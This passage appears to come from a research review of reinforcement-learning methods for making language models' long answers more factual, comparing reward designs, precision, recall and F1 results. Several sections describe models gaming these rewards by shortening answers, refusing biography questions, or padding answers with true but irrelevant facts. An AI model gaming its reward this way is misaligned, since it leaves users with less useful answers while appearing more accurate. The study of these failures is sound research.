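| Recall | 30% | 90% |
| F1 | 45% | 82% |

F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and it is low if either is low. The short answer scores higher on precision alone, although it omits 21 of the 30 facts. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which won't suit every use. The long answer contains nine errors instead of one, and someone who can't check them might reasonably prefer the short answer.

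Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case when they retrained five methods meant to improve factuality. One of them, FAITH (unrelated to either FaithRL), shortened the average biography from 274 words to three. Precision rose from 35.1% in the untrained model to 37.4%, the highest in their comparison, while recall fell from 47.2% to 1.9%.

Recall is harder to measure because there is rarely a list of the facts an answer needs. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) notes that most research on long answers has measured precision. A common shortcut for recall is min(1, S/K), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the median number of claims that a group of models makes. With this shortcut, Amatya and colleagues could change the F1 of identical answers by more than 10 points just by changing the group of models. The shortcut also counts true claims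 that don't answer the question.

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) instead extracted reference facts from retrieved documents and checked whether answers contained them. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs, GPT-4o mini made 5.2 claims per reference fact and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1. Gemini's recall was only slightly higher (44.4% against 42.6%), so writing more is not a reliable way to cover more of the important facts. Gemini's precision was ten points lower (28.6% against 38.6%), though many of the unsupported claims may be true and simply missing from the retrieved documents.

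### A reward that one false claim can cancel

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small reasoning models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, on both short and long answers. Some of the long questions came with a reference text. For the others, the model answered from memory and only the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, saw the sources. The reward for a long answer was

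r = c − 0.2 · f − 0.2 · d.

Here c is 1 if the sources support every claim in the answer and 0 otherwise. The format penalty f is 1 for garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty d is 1 for a bare answer, 0.5 for one with some extra information and 0 for one with a lot. For short answers, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer.

The all-or-nothing term strongly favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 3 claims has an expected reward of 0.66 even with the full density penalty, compared with 0.36 for an answer with 20 claims and no penalty.

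Hallucination on short questions fell sharply. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's rate of wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, and its accuracy rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the model declining to answer.

The table shows the results for long answers. FACTS Grounding questions come with a long document, while FactScore tests biographies written from memory. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

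| Model and test | Claims supported (%) | Claims per answer | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 83.6 → 93.1 | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, FactScore | 28.7 → 75.7 | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 89.9 → 97.3 | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 85.2 → 94.0 | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
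| MiMo-7B, FactScore | 19.1 → 27.2 | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 84.7 → 91.2 | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |

Unsupported claims became rarer in every row, both as a share of claims and per answer. But in five of the six rows, the answers also contained fewer supported claims, and MiMo's answers on FACTS Grounding lost more than half of theirs. We can't tell how much this matters because Wang and colleagues didn't measure recall. If a question needs only four facts, cutting an answer from twelve supported claims to five may lose nothing important.

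Qwen3-4B's biographies are the exception, as they gained supported claims. This may be partly luck, since the test used only 100 biographies. In a version of the training that scored only the final answer, supported claims in Qwen's biographies fell to about 2.7.

Refusals also affect these results, because an answer with no claims counts as fully correct. The share of biographies with no unsupported claims rose from 5.0% to 44.2% for Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues checked by hand and found that their trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography questions, so refusals probably account for most of the rise.

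### Three attempts to stop answers shrinking

Wang and colleagues noticed that the models were avoiding errors by giving brief or uninformative answers, and they tried three remedies. One of them, the density penalty, was already part of the main reward, so the answers in the table shrank despite it.

Another remedy was to give a reward of 1 when a judge found the new answer more informative than the untrained model's, regardless of accuracy. This hardly increased the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the untrained model's answers contained so many false claims that the judge preferred the shorter new answers anyway.

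The last remedy rewarded the ratio of claims in the new answer to claims in the untrained model's answer, capped at 1. Answers got longer late in training, but this remedy had the lowest accuracy of the three on all three tests. This is unsurprising, since a false claim raised the ratio as much as a true one.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the judge should check the reasoning chain in addition to the answer. In one version, the judge checked every claim in the chain. This helped on FACTS Grounding but hurt on LongFact, perhaps because the judge marked tentative statements as false even when the model later corrected them. In another version, the model summarised its reasoning and the judge checked only the summary. They concluded that supervising the chain did not significantly improve long answers and that checking all of it took a lot of computation.

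The main experiments use the summary version, though the results give little reason to prefer it. Scoring only the answer produced a higher share of fully supported answers in four of the six comparisons. A long answer already gives the judge many claims to check, so checking the chain may add less than it does when the answer is a single word.

### Learning to Reason for Factuality: precision, detail and relevance

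*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) first compares reasoning and non-reasoning models on six sets of long-form questions. DeepSeek-R1 had lower average precision than DeepSeek-V3 (44.7% against 55.0%) and also made fewer supported claims per answer (27.0 against 30.7). QwQ-32B seems to have traded precision for detail, since its precision was 13 points below that of Qwen2.5-32B but it made more supported claims per answer (27.3 against 21.9).

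They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before giving long answers. They warn that a model can increase a reward for precision by writing less, since one safe fact is much easier to get right than fifty. If detail is rewarded too, the model can add correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

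Their reward therefore has three terms:

r = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · w

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that web search results support. The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. The third is meant to keep answers relevant, with w equal to 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted output scores −1. Chen and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small weights stay small.

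The table shows averages over the six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

| Reward terms | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
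| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Surprisingly, the precision reward alone didn't make the answers less detailed. They gained supported claims, but the win rate fell because some of the added facts had little to do with the question. The "+ 1" in the formula may partly explain why the answers gained claims. An answer with only one claim scores 0.5 if the claim is true, while an answer with nine claims scores 0.9 if all of them are true. A model whose precision stays the same therefore scores higher by making more claims.

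Adding the detail term without the relevance term further improved the answers' scores on the factual measures but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. A high weight on detail had a similar effect even with the relevance term included.

The main model used only precision and relevance, with μ = 0.1 and no weight on detail. The worked example suggests how this can still favour a complete answer. On the precision term, the short answer scores 9/11, or 0.82, and the long one scores 27/37, or 0.73. If the judge prefers the long answer to the reference but does not prefer the short one, the long answer's total rises to 0.83, slightly above the short answer's 0.82.

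The main model's unsupported claims fell by about half, from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, while its supported claims rose by 23%. This is much better evidence of improvement than a rise in precision alone, which can come from including fewer facts. Much of the improvement seems to come from reinforcement learning. Before that step, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own most precise responses, which raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims to 17.5 per answer.

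Reasoning chains and answers both grew much longer early in reinforcement learning, then levelled off. Hallucination fell without the chains getting shorter, though this doesn't show that longer chains helped.

#### Reproducing the gains

Amatya and colleagues trained a model with this method, using about 11% of the original training steps and updating only a small set of added parameters. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original paper, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. The training was too limited for this to be a fair test of the full method.

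The reward also rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, but this short training run doesn't appear to have made such claims more common. They appeared in 36% of the retrained model's biographies, and the other models that gave long answers had similar or higher rates, up to 46%.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of this type as a baseline, and its effect varied by model. Average F1 over five tests, using the S/K shortcut for recall, rose from 61.5% to 68.0% for Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 65.6% to 65.2% for Qwen3-8B.

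### Rewarding coverage directly

Chen and colleagues' detail term counts true claims whether or not the answer needs them. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a checklist of facts for each question. To build it, they had the untrained model answer the question eight times, kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, and removed duplicates and unimportant facts. During training, the model earned reward for covering the checklist and for not contradicting it. A separate truthfulness reward came from a smaller model that estimated whether each claim was true.

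The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's results on LongWiki, a test of long answers based on Wikipedia. All figures are percentages. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 100%.

| Factual rewards | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 66.1 | 43.5 | 51.1 |
| Checklist only | 67.8 | 42.4 | 50.8 |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9 | 72.4 | 42.2 |
| Both | 68.1 | 55.2 | 56.8 |

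With only the truthfulness reward, precision rose by 29 points and recall fell by 29. With both rewards, precision rose by 12 points and recall rose by 2. The general reward also included a penalty on answer length, but that penalty can't explain the differences between the training runs if all of them used it.

The checklist contains only facts that the untrained model produced at least once in eight attempts. It therefore rewards the model for stating those facts more consistently, and cannot reward facts that appeared in none of the attempts.

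A reward for coverage alone causes the opposite problem. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical questions with a reward for meeting a list of criteria, most of which described content to include. Recall, the weighted share of criteria the answers met, rose from 22.6% to 35.7%. But the answers became nearly four times as long, and precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

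This study defines precision more strictly, counting a sentence only if it is both correct and necessary. Sentences that address the same criterion split one unit of credit equally, so if there are five, each gets 0.2. A sentence whose total credit is below a threshold counts as unnecessary. This makes repeating a useful fact less rewarding than under SCM-GRPO's structure reward.

When Ryu and colleagues used F1 as the reward, recall was 32.5%, precision was 53.2%, and the answers were about 45% longer than before training. The judge now preferred them 68.0% of the time. Replacing F1 with the simple average of precision and recall raised precision by another two points but lowered recall by six. With an average, high precision makes up for low recall much more than it does with F1. In the worked example, the short answer's average is 60%, but its F1 is 45%.

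### Unreliable steps that stay in the chain

All the precision and recall figures in this section describe final answers. A long chain of reasoning can precede a short answer, and the chain can contain doubtful claims that the answer leaves out. Luo and colleagues used this by fine-tuning models to label each step of the chain as reliable or unreliable and then build the answer from the reliable steps. The training labels came from checking each step's claims against web search results.

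This method raised average F1 from 65.6% to 69.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 61.5% to 71.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, more than the reinforcement learning baselines did. Unlike FSPO and FaithRL (Nie et al.), it lets the model explore a doubtful possibility in its reasoning, as long as the model recognises the uncertainty before writing the answer.

### Asking for a short answer

Users and developers often shorten answers by asking for brevity, which doesn't change the model's parameters. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested such instructions on 17 language models. Many of the questions came from satirical articles, so they rested on false premises. One question was which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. A good answer would reject the premise, but one model described a secret agreement with Italy.

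The researchers compared neutral instructions, such as telling the model to answer the user's questions, with instructions to be brief. They used several wordings of each instruction so that the result would not depend on one phrase. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. Eleven of the 17 models tested were significantly worse at resisting misinformation when told to be brief, with scores falling by up to 20%.

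*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) suggests that the models didn't have enough room to correct the premise. Suppose someone asks what Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize for in 1911. "Discovering radium and polonium" is a natural short answer and correctly describes the 1911 prize, but it doesn't correct the false premise. A better answer would add that this was her second prize and that she won her first in 1903 for research on radiation, but that correction is longer than the answer itself.

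Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, since a correction like "That was her second prize" is also short. An instruction to answer in a few words may imply that the question has a simple answer, which would encourage the model to accept the premise. Le Jeune and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

Le Jeune and colleagues' result also may not apply to training for brevity. A model rewarded for both correctness and shortness could learn to drop filler but still correct false premises, if its training questions included them. And a length reward on the reasoning chain, such as SCM-GRPO's, doesn't necessarily limit the length of the answer. Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately tested only models that don't write a reasoning chain, so we don't know whether checking the premise in a chain first would prevent the errors that brief answers caused.
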